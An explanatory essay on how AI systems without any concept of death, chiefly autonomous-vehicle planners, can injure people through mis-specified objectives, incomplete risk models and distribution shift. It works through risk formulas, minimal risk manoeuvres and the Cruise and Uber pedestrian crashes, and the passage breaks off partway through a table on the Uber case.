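# Can an AI system with no concept of death endanger people by accident?

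## What does the claim say?

The claim is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can select actions that kill people even if it has no notion that people die, no wish to go on existing and no hostility to anyone. Researchers usually call injuries and deaths "accidents" when no person or machine wanted them to happen. They treat accidents separately from the use of AI as a weapon and from AI systems that work against their own developers. *Death by AI* (Tuovinen, 2026), a survey of fatal incidents, begins by contrasting the machines that turn on humans in science fiction with real systems, which have no intentions or emotions but have contributed to many documented injuries and deaths.

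A driverless car, for example, brakes when a woman steps off the kerb at a crossing because its program assigns a higher penalty to hitting her than to slowing down. Nothing in the program represents her death. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner of this kind. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and sets aside those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path remains. It then gives each remaining path a penalty and selects the path with the lowest penalty. It calculates the risk to each road user the car has detected by multiplying the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, which is scored from 0 for a collision that hurts nobody to 1 for the greatest possible harm.

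The harm score comes from physics and crash statistics. In the authors' formula, each party's change in speed in a collision depends on the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 kilometres per hour and the car's by about 2. A curve that the authors fitted to American crash records then converts that change and the area of impact into the probability of a serious injury. The pedestrian's score is high, which counts heavily against a path that would hit her. The authors decline to judge whether death is worse than an injury that limits a person for life, so the scale does not score death separately.

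Other planners use other numbers, and a probability, a sum of money or an arbitrary number of points can each make a car brake. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds up four penalties (risk from other traffic, crossing the road boundary, missing the planned speed, straying from the route), with weights the researchers set by hand. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a large language model retunes the penalties whenever the car meets a new scenario or receives a new query, but it cannot change a very large fixed penalty that applies once the collision probability passes a threshold. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues propose that a car's laser scanner prioritize crosswalks because of the "financial consequences" of missing a pedestrian.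 The cycling site road.cc reported an illustration from a Google patent in which hitting a pedestrian has a "risk magnitude" of 100,000, against 5,000 for a collision with a truck.

Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that it would be absurd to place a duty not to kill on an autonomous vehicle, which is not a moral agent, but that it makes good sense to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

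### The argument in steps

The claim seems to have no founding text. Its parts lie scattered across engineering papers, policy essays and forum posts, and together they make an argument like this:

1. The system's actions affect people's safety.
2. The system selects its actions by an objective and a risk model, and these leave out some harms to people or measure them wrongly.
3. Conditions in use depart from the risk model.
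4. Therefore some of the actions that the system selects injure people, although nobody aimed at that.

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which defines an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that an AI system may show in use because it was badly designed. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which would have an accident in this sense if it poked a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to clean. In the forum discussion *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one participant complains that "accident" sounds minor, because it suggests a broken plate but would also have to cover a destroyed universe. That is a fair point about tone, but the definition covers harm of any size.

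An *objective* is the quantity that engineers built or trained a system to raise or lower when it selects actions. For the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, it is a combined total of risk, discomfort and lost travel time. A *risk model* is the set of situations that a system treats as possible, with its ratings of how likely and how bad each one is. It might include a forecast of where each pedestrian will walk and a score for the harm of hitting them. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions engineers built or trained a system for and the conditions it meets in use. For example, the cleaning robot, which has never seen a pet, finds one in an office and washes it with soap. A *side effect* is a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its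 path.

Step 1 is obviously true of a car. It once looked doubtful for software that only produces text, and Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that systems that only give recommendations have relatively limited potential to cause harm. The incidents Tuovinen describes weaken that assumption. They include the deaths of people who followed directions from a navigation app, and two suicides in which observers suspect that conversations with a chatbot played a part.

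Step 2 can hold even when the engineers are careful. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their planner. It sums risk only over the road users it detects, so a person the sensors miss adds nothing to the calculated risk of any path. Its collision probabilities account for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not about whether the car has detected and located them correctly. The planner also cannot require zero risk, because a car that accepted none would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Any planner that has to finish its calculation before the car reaches the crossing will leave something out.

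For step 3, Roff observes that a vehicle that learns from past episodes comes with no guarantee about how it will behave in new ones. Amodei and colleagues add that such a system can fail with high confidence. They imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid, wrongly computes that one region is short of power, and overloads the grid.

Steps 2 and 3 describe separate routes to injury, and either is enough alone. A wrong objective does damage "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data" (Amodei and colleagues), since a robot may predict perfectly that the vase will fall and still knock it over. A correct objective still leads to injury if the system's picture of the world is wrong. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates harms from misdirected competence from harms from incompetence, and points out that making systems more competent can look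 like progress to researchers worried about incompetence and like added danger to those worried about misdirected competence. More skill would help the robot that washes the pet, but it wouldn't protect the vase, and a robot that can move more boxes might break more vases.

Step 4 does not strictly follow from the other three. The selected actions may never cause the harm that the objective omits, and the path with the lowest modelled cost may be safe even if the forecast is wrong. The argument also needs the premise that, at least sometimes, the action with the lowest modelled cost is in fact dangerous and no emergency brake or human supervisor steps in. Amodei and colleagues give one reason to accept this. People have arranged the world more or less to suit themselves, so a disturbance that ignores their preferences will on average make things worse, and a system may cause a large disturbance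 for a tiny gain on its task. Repetition is another reason. If a dangerous coincidence has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each trip, and trips are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in a million trips is about 63 percent. The conclusion is therefore hard to reject for any system in wide use, but it is weak, because "some" may mean one injury in a decade or thousands in a year.

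### Three meanings of "no concept of death"

None of the four steps mentions death. The phrase "no concept of death" is there to answer a natural doubt that a machine without this concept could kill anyone. The phrase can mean at least three different things.

Having "no concept of death" can mean that the system has no idea of its own end. This has little direct bearing on whether the system hurts other people, and it doesn't determine how the system treats itself. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI has no survival instinct, but it keeps the robot out of the way of trucks because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee.

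It can also mean that the system has no representation of the fact that people can die, as with the braking car. The car's planner represents masses, speeds and a score between 0 and 1, and the car drives very cautiously near the woman on the crossing as long as that score tracks what would happen to her.

A system may also have a concept of death that doesn't affect its choices. Suppose a hospital buys software to schedule its ambulances. The software's data include an accurate estimate of deaths for every schedule, but its objective is to save fuel, so the estimate has no effect on which schedule it picks. The usual word for this is *indifference*, which means giving no weight to an outcome when selecting an action, whether or not the system can represent that outcome. Amodei and colleagues use the word for objectives that cover one aspect of the environment and thereby "implicitly express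 indifference" to the rest. In this use, the word describes the objective and doesn't imply that the machine is cold.

These conditions can occur separately, and they matter to different degrees. The car has no concept of human death but still avoids the pedestrian, because its objective gives weight to a proxy for injury. The ambulance software has the estimate and sends the ambulances out too late. A system protects people by giving weight to some quantity that closely tracks real injury, so a concept of death would help only if it improved that quantity or increased its weight. Whether current systems have such a concept is an empirical question, but the argument does not depend on the answer.

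The ambulance case also shows how definitions of an accident differ. Amodei and colleagues look at what the designers intended, so the deaths count as accidents under their definition if the hospital and the software's makers never wanted anyone to die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word only for harm that happens without people or AI systems realising the consequences, and software that accurately forecasts deaths doesn't fit that description well.

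### A missing cause and a missing restraint

Neither a machine's lack of malice nor its lack of conscience is enough to show whether it is safe. The lack of malice removes one cause of harm. A driver who hates someone may steer at him, but a self-driving car's planner will not do that if its objective contains no reward for hitting anyone. The lack of any regard for life also removes a restraint. A driver who glimpses something odd in the road may slow down before she can tell what it is, because she dreads killing somebody. If the planner assigns no penalty to hitting that shape, the car keeps its speed.

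The total risk also depends on how good the sensors are, how well the machine's penalties match real injuries, how fast it moves and how many copies of it are in use. A machine with no concept of death could still turn out safer than a person who has one. Human drivers in the United States have more than 5.5 million crashes a year, according to Roff, and more than 30,000 people die on the roads. Alcohol, distraction, drugs or fatigue is involved in over 40 percent of the fatal crashes. Roff estimates that if everyone there used self-driving vehicles, at least 12,000 fewer people might die each year. Her estimate assumes that the vehicles would add no new kinds of fatal crash, which the argument in steps gives reason to question.

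Writers outside engineering tend to identify the same source of danger. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* attributes it to unconstrained objectives and treats machine consciousness as irrelevant. A forum post, *Fear not super intelligence, fear scaled super idiocy*, comes close to stating the whole claim when it describes a system that takes the shortest path to a lower loss (the number that training reduces), even if that path is catastrophic, without hating anyone or plotting. The post claims more than the argument supports, because a short path that ignores people is often harmless to them.

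### How likely, and how bad

The argument shows that an AI system with no concept of death can endanger people by accident, but not how often or how severely. Incident counts alone are not enough to determine either. Tuovinen found well over 30 fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, but in many of them it is unclear whether the automation was switched on, and a popular make of car will appear more often because more people drive it.

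Views on severity differ widely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, retells a well-known thought experiment in which an advanced AI assigned to make paper clips eliminates humankind with "no trace of malign intent". The story shows that the absence of malice does not limit how much damage an AI can do. It also assumes the machine has enormous power from the start, and does not estimate how likely such a machine is.

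In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) judge severe harm from an AI system's unknowing mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from malicious users or from systems that knowingly act against their developers. By severe they mean harm on the scale of humanity, so their judgement is compatible with a steady toll of smaller accidents, such as deaths at crossings. They reason that testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they grant that this is partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. They expect the same practices to work about as well on AI. However, step 3 of the argument concerns conditions that nobody thought to test, where testing is less likely to find failures.

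## How can minimising risk endanger people?

A system that always picks the action with the lowest estimated risk can still pick a dangerous one, because the estimates come from a model that may be wrong. If the model underestimates the danger of one action more than that of another, the system can choose the action that hurts someone.

Suppose a system has to choose an action *a* without knowing which situation *s* it is in. It assigns each situation in its model a probability, q(s), and assigns each action a cost in that situation, c(a, s). It then picks the action for which this sum is lowest:

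modelled risk of *a* = Σ q(s) × c(a, s)

The people nearby bear a different sum. It runs over every situation that can occur, and it uses the true probability p(s) and the true harm h(a, s):

real risk of *a* = Σ p(s) × h(a, s)

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes planning by expected cost, as in the modelled sum, as by far the most common approach to uncertainty in robotics. Some planners instead minimise the probability of failing a task, which is the same as minimising expected cost when failure has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0.

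An error in a system's risk estimates does damage when it changes how the system ranks its actions. If the model halves every estimate, the ranking stays the same and the system chooses as before. But picking the action with the lowest estimate tends to favour actions whose risk the model underestimates. Imagine a planner that compares 100 paths, one of which crosses black ice that is missing from the model. A driver who picked a path at random would cross the ice one time in a hundred. But the icy lane may be empty because other drivers avoid it, and the model gives empty lanes a low risk estimate. If that path's estimate is the lowest of the 100, the planner crosses the ice every time.

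### Two options after an impact

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A driverless car has just hit something. It can stop in its lane, where another car may run into it, at an expected cost of 5. It can also pull over to the kerb, at an expected cost of 1. If there is a person trapped underneath, pulling over drags them along the road and adds a cost of 10,000. (A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did pull over with a pedestrian underneath it in 2023.)

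Let p be the chance that somebody is under the car. Pulling over then has an expected harm of 1 + 10,000p, and stopping has a harm of 5 whether or not anybody is there. The two are equal when p is 0.0004, or one in 2,500, so the car should pull over only if p is lower. Suppose the true chance after this kind of impact is 0.01. Pulling over then has an expected harm of 101, about twenty times that of stopping. A system that minimises risk can still pull over, for any of three reasons.

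The model may leave out the trapped person. The engineers listed collisions with cars, kerbs and bollards, but nobody thought of a person under the chassis. The modelled sum has no term for her, so pulling over comes out at 1 and the car pulls over. Much of the vocabulary of risk doesn't cover this case. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes international standards that tie risk to objectives and uncertainty, and concludes that a risk concerns a known event whose occurrence or consequences are uncertain. The calculation omits an event that nobody has named, rather than counting it as a small risk. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) recounts a related distinction by the economist Frank Knight between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they can't.

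The model may include the trapped person but assign no penalty to her injury. Better information does not correct this. Even if the sensors detected somebody under the car with 99 percent confidence, the model would still give pulling over an expected penalty of 1, when the true figure is 9,901. Setting the injury penalty too low can cause the same error. At a true chance of 0.01, any figure below 400 gives pulling over a lower expected penalty than stopping, so entering 300 leads to the same choice as entering zero.

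Published research on learned driving has included crash penalties that are far too low. Researchers often train a driving system with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes designs that penalise a minor bump at low speed as much as hitting pedestrians at high speed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated, for a set of published reward functions, how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher than driving it. Even under the most cautious function, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. One reason to use a mild penalty is that a system that drives badly at the start of its training may learn from a heavy one never to move. The 2021 paper responds that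 this effect depends on how well the system currently drives, which suggests that a mild penalty should not be kept once the system is trained.

Finally, the model may include the right situation and penalty but get the probability wrong. If it puts the chance of a trapped person at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the expected penalty for pulling over comes out at 1 + 1 = 2. That is less than 5, so the car pulls over, although the true expected penalty is 101. This error is harder to spot than the others because an inspector reading the model would find the trapped person in it, with a suitably large penalty.

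Of these three errors, a missing cost makes the system's objective wrong, while a missing situation or a wrong probability makes its model of the world wrong. Amodei and colleagues add that accidents can also happen when designers can evaluate the correct objective but find it too expensive to do so often. In the example, a person who looked at the camera pictures after every impact might catch all three errors, but if the company checked only one impact in fifty, the car would have to extrapolate for the other forty-nine.

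### The minimal risk condition

Engineers expect a car to meet situations that its planner can't handle, so they give it a fallback. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the end state of this fallback a *minimal risk condition*. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of this state as a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or the automated system may bring about to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The regulatory definition in the same paper describes the manoeuvre that leads to this state, a minimal risk manoeuvre, as stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition".

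Those last words are too reassuring, because "minimal" means the lowest available risk, which may still be high. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, distinguish a minimised risk from an accepted one and point out that a car can complete its manoeuvre exactly as designed and still stop in a position that nobody would accept. In the example, if society tolerated only costs below 3, stopping in the lane at 5 would be the minimal risk condition whenever somebody was under the car, but it would not count as safe. The standard's wording also refers to the risk of a crash, but for the person under the car the crash has already happened, and the car's next movement is now the threat.

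No single fallback is safest everywhere, because the danger of stopping depends on where the car is and why it stopped. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from a failed power supply or a sudden patch of fog to violent passengers. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe because traffic approaches so fast. The hard shoulder is usually the best place to stop on a motorway, though it is not always safe enough. Stopping in the lane is less dangerous in a city, where the difference in speed is smaller and other drivers are more used to stopped cars.

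Moving the car afterwards can also be dangerous. A remote operator may lose the connection halfway and leave the car somewhere worse. A faulty car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have been treating it as an obstacle may not expect it to move again. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options. European rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone, but Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for what should happen next.

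The fallback can also depend on the thing that has failed. Brettin, Salem and colleagues describe an automated car that needs a remote operator to guide it through a construction site. If the radio link drops halfway, the operator can no longer steer, and the automated system is outside the conditions its engineers designed it for, so it may have no proper manoeuvre available. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

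Many concepts for remotely driven cars rely on hard braking when control is lost, but this can cause the car behind to crash into them. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulated this risk using about 186,000 starting scenes from recordings of real traffic on a straight urban street. In each simulation, the car in front lost its connection and braked to a standstill, while the driver behind followed one of two simple models of human braking. Any immediate, substantial braking led to high collision rates. Drivers can often see why the car in front might brake, such as a red light or a child at the kerb, but they cannot see that it has lost its radio connection. Gentler braking gives the car behind more time, but it also lets the uncontrolled car travel further, with more chance of leaving its lane or hitting something ahead. The study shows only that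 such collisions are plausible and does not estimate how often they would happen on real roads.

### When standing still does the harm

A rule that every car must stop and stay put would save the trapped person in the example, but it would fail in other situations that the model leaves out. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a probability r that the stopped car blocks the only lane an ambulance can use and the delay causes harm of 10,000 to somebody further up the road. The expected harm from stopping is then 5 + 10,000r. Once r passes 0.0096, or roughly one in a hundred, stopping is worse than pulling over, even with the 1 percent chance that somebody is under the car.

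*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public records of cases in which stationary vehicles got in the way. After a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, a driverless car reportedly stalled in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. During a power outage, driverless cars stopped where they were, and other drivers had to swerve around them. In severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

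Tandon and colleagues trace these cases to the assumption, behind the minimal risk condition, that less movement means less risk and that everybody else can adapt to a stationary car. The car in the Austin shooting hit nobody, so its stop would count as a success if only collisions were measured. In the terms of the example, the ambulance's delay is a missing cost, or perhaps a missing situation. Several cars running the same software can also stop in the same place at once, and even a good stopping place may then be too small. Kröger and Brettin mention this as an unsolved problem for fleets designed to use the road shoulder.

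Inaction can also have effects outside traffic. Designers often penalise a robot's side effects by comparing its plan with a passive alternative in which it stops. Amodei and colleagues warn that stopping "may be anything but passive", for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) gave the *freezing robot problem* its usual definition. Once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot either freezes or makes unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid collisions. People regularly walk through crowds this complex, so a safe path usually exists.

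In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that robots freeze in crowds mainly because their planners treat people as moving obstacles that never respond to the robot. If a group of people walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, and the planner finds no way through. In reality one of them would turn sideways and let the robot pass, but the model leaves out this possibility. Vague forecasts can also make a robot freeze. If it cannot predict where each person will be in three seconds, it must treat a large area around each of them as occupied, and in a crowd these areas soon cover the whole floor. More precise forecasts would not be enough to fix the problem, because a planner that ignores how people respond can freeze even with a perfect forecast of each person's path.

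The unnecessary manoeuvres can be worse than the freezing. Trautman reports a run in which a robot drove into a wall while trying to make way for people. He tested several planners in a busy university dining hall, over 488 runs, with up to about one person per square metre. A planner that modelled people as cooperative did about as well as human operators who steered the robot remotely. A planner that did not was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its model of people was more pessimistic and less realistic, and the pessimism did not make the robot safer.

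A robot can be overcautious without stopping completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the definition to cases such as an automated car that creeps across an intersection, and cites results in which performance fell to about a third at crowd densities where no robot had yet frozen. It also includes the opposite mistake, in which a robot merges too fast into a stream of pedestrians. In both cases the robot's pace doesn't match that of the people around it.

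Large penalties for collisions can themselves teach a robot to freeze, as Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) note. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* compares several planners in a simulated arena of three metres by three. One of them, a standard geometric method, knew every pedestrian's true position and speed, which no real robot does. With 11 pedestrians, it reached its goal without touching anyone in 95 percent of runs. With 21, it did so in 75 percent and spent more of its time standing still. The paper's own learned planner kept moving and reached the goal in over 98 percent of runs at every density, but with 21 pedestrians it did so without a collision in only 86 percent. It therefore arrived after bumping into somebody in more than one run in nine, which a count of arrivals alone would not show.

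### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

An expected cost can be low even when a disaster is possible, if the disaster is rare. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the *average* behaviour of her car is not to crash. At the other extreme, judging each action by its worst possible outcome would keep the car in the garage, as would demanding zero risk. They recommend measures between these extremes. An important one is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which they note banking regulators have adopted for market risk.

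CVaR at level α is the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α is 0.01, the system ignores the better 99 percent of what might happen and averages over the remaining 1 percent. The formula builds on a simpler quantity, the value at risk. VaR(u) is the smallest cost z for which the probability of a cost above z is at most u. Then:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

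At α = 1 this is the ordinary expected cost, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

Suppose the car's model puts the chance of a trapped person at 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The worst 1 percent of the modelled outcomes of pulling over then includes 0.01 percent with a trapped person, each with a penalty of 10,001, and 0.99 percent without one, each with a penalty of 1. The average penalty is (0.0001 × 10,001 + 0.0099 × 1) ÷ 0.01 = 101. If stopping has a penalty of 5 in every outcome, the car now stops, because risk aversion has made up for the bad estimate.

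This success depends on the assumption that stopping always incurs a loss of 5. The 5 could equally stand for a one-in-2,000 chance of a rear-end collision with a loss of 10,000. In that case the CVaR of stopping is 0.0005 × 10,000 ÷ 0.01 = 500, which is more than 101, so the car pulls over. A risk-averse objective gives extra weight to every rare disaster in the model, so whether it helps also depends on how the model describes the alternatives. It can also make the car too cautious. If stopping does incur a steady loss of 5, CVaR at 1 percent rules out pulling over as soon as the modelled chance of a trapped person exceeds one in 250,000, a hundred times lower than the correct threshold. Even with accurate estimates, the car would then often stop in traffic when it should have cleared the lane.

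CVaR doesn't help when the model leaves out a situation or a cost. Pulling over then has a cost of 1 in every outcome the model contains, so the average over the worst 1 percent of outcomes is 1, as are the average over the worst millionth and the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone define their measures over a fixed set of possible outcomes, each with a probability and a cost, so no way of averaging those outcomes can account for one outside the set.

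A related approach, *distributional robustness*, allows for errors in the probabilities themselves. The system considers a range of probability distributions and prepares for the one with the highest expected loss. CVaR is a special case. At a level of 1 percent, it equals the highest expected loss possible if the true probability of any outcome may be up to a hundred times its modelled value. This is why CVaR worked for the car whose estimate was a hundred times too low. But an outcome that the model omits has a modelled probability of zero, which stays zero however large the multiplier.

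### Is this only bad engineering?

The example describes incompetent engineering. A good team would have included the trapped person in the model, given her injury enough weight and estimated its probability properly, and minimising risk would then have protected her. A system can still kill by accident, because an accident caused by bad engineering is still an accident. But no amount of diligence would remove all the errors.

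Diligence removes many of these flaws. Someone who notices a missing cost can correct it in a minute. A camera or pressure sensor under the car could replace the vague estimate of 0.01 with a probability close to 0 or 1. The car could then pull over safely in nearly every case and stop in the rest. Kröger and Brettin recommend several kinds of sensor with different ranges, duplicate power supplies, algorithms that check one another and more simulation of very rare events. They consider further improvement feasible, though difficult and expensive.

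More data can correct a wrong probability, but only slowly when the event is rare. If one impact in a hundred leaves a person trapped under the car, a company that has recorded 100 such impacts has a 37 percent chance of having seen no one trapped. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is below the threshold of 0.0004, it would need roughly 7,500 impacts with no one trapped. No manufacturer will want to collect that evidence on the road, so it has to rely on simulations, which contain only the situations that somebody put into them.

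The data also have to come from conditions like those in which the system will work. Zhang and colleagues trained a planner with 11 to 16 pedestrians and gave it input slots for more, which stayed empty throughout training. In tests, the planner reached its goal without a collision in 95 percent of runs with 15 pedestrians, 25 percent with 17, and 2 percent with 21. A simple change that kept the extra slots empty at any crowd size raised the success rate with 17 to 94 percent. The case partly supports the objection, since the fault was easy to repair once the researchers understood it. But the planner had performed very well in crowds of the size it was trained on, and only a test with a larger crowd exposed the fault.

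The errors that remain are those that engineers cannot list in advance. Amodei and colleagues note that a designer can penalise a robot for knocking over a vase, but may not be able to identify and penalise everything else it might break. Kröger and Brettin include a category for situations that are "beyond imagination" or so improbable that the designers left them out, and they expect some uncertainty to remain after any amount of improvement. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* accepts that the unknown possibilities are infinite in number, but suggests that most of them may be only theoretical, given what people already know about the world. That may well be true, but a fleet that drives millions of kilometres a day will encounter some of the possibilities that are not just theoretical.

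It would help if a system could detect when a situation was unfamiliar, but its own measure of uncertainty is a poor guide. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls it a forgotten lesson that developers train every model in a closed world and then use it in an open one, and that a model's uncertainty doesn't reliably reveal inputs of a kind absent from its training data. The car in the example might report high confidence that it had hit a bollard.

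Engineers could also add a catch-all entry to the model, such as "something else is wrong", with a probability and an amount of harm. Deciding which actions the entry should count against is difficult. If it adds the same amount to stopping and to pulling over, their order doesn't change. If it counts only against moving, it protects the person under the car but keeps the ambulance waiting. If it counts only against standing still, it lets the ambulance through but endangers the person. To set the entry correctly, the engineers would need to know something about a situation they hadn't foreseen.

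Calling a human for help avoids some of this, since a person can recognise a situation that nobody listed. Kröger and Brettin think remote operators will be indispensable while automated cars are new, but point out that the operator's main source of information is the stranded car, including its sensors. If no camera covers the space under the car, the operator can't see the person there either.

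## What do real accidents show?

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) to pull over, with her underneath. The car recorded nearly everything, so investigators could trace in detail how software with no aim of hurting anyone came to injure her.

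### The Cruise collision

Cruise commissioned two reports. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause, using data Cruise supplied. Cruise (2024) published both, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and assessed the safety engineering, which was outside the scope of both reports.

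The Cruise car, with nobody in it, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both pulled away. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the next lane. The Cruise car hit her there at 18.6 miles per hour, and the Nissan's driver fled.

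The Cruise car had begun tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. Almost five seconds before that impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But Exponent found that the planner checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route, not with each other. After the Nissan hit her, the tracking became intermittent. The software detected occupied space ahead instead of a pedestrian, and it sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before the car hit her.

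Cruise's engineers had designed the software to rank each collision by how likely it was to have injured somebody and choose a stopping manoeuvre to match. It treated every object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, so at this stage it did not matter that the car had lost track of what the woman was. The software also inferred which side of the car had been hit from the object's tracked position just before the impact. She was lying so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact. It rated that as less severe than a frontal impact, so the car began to pull over, away from traffic, to reach a minimal risk condition instead of making an emergency stop.

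The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another. If the software had identified the side of the impact correctly, or if the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

After a GM Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, it dragged her 20 feet, accelerating to 7.7 miles per hour. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made the wheels turn at different rates. A monitor for mechanical trouble detected the mismatch and put the car into a degraded mode, in which it stopped. Koopman notes that the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman was injured but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis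 reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

Exponent found no sign that a broken sensor, a failed computer or a software fault had contributed. The case closely fits the definition of an accident, since the parts worked as built and nobody wanted the result. It fits the formula in the last section less well, because Cruise's public account describes rules that match types of collision to types of stop, and does not show the car adding up probabilities and penalties. But the weakness is the same. Cruise had chosen a sensible response to a side impact, and the car used it when a woman was under its wheels. The software already gave plenty of weight to avoiding injury, so a heavier penalty would not have helped while it wrongly located her beside the car.

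Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman completely only by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane. Drivers typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so a human would probably have hit her too. Koopman holds the car to a higher standard, partly because the industry advertises superhuman reactions. He thinks it should have slowed down earlier, because a pedestrian was stranded in traffic and was then struck a few feet away. He adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane because its model predicted that she would be gone in time.

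Exponent and Koopman agree about the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman thinks the car should have needed approval from Cruise's remote assistants before it moved again. It started moving about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and it was already pulling over by the time the assistants connected.

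Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* says that a car may pull over after a collision when it should stay still, which could increase the risk of injury. The whole fleet had this flaw, so any of the cars could have made the same error if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it.

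More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, Quinn Emanuel found. At those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel did not find that anybody had set out to mislead. But Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The case affects how far accident records can be trusted, because much of what regulators know about such crashes comes first from the companies involved.

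### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Five years earlier, a test vehicle had killed a pedestrian even though its software had detected her in good time. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system struck Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

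The car's radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software then changed its classification of her again and again, as the NTSB reconstructed from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
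| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
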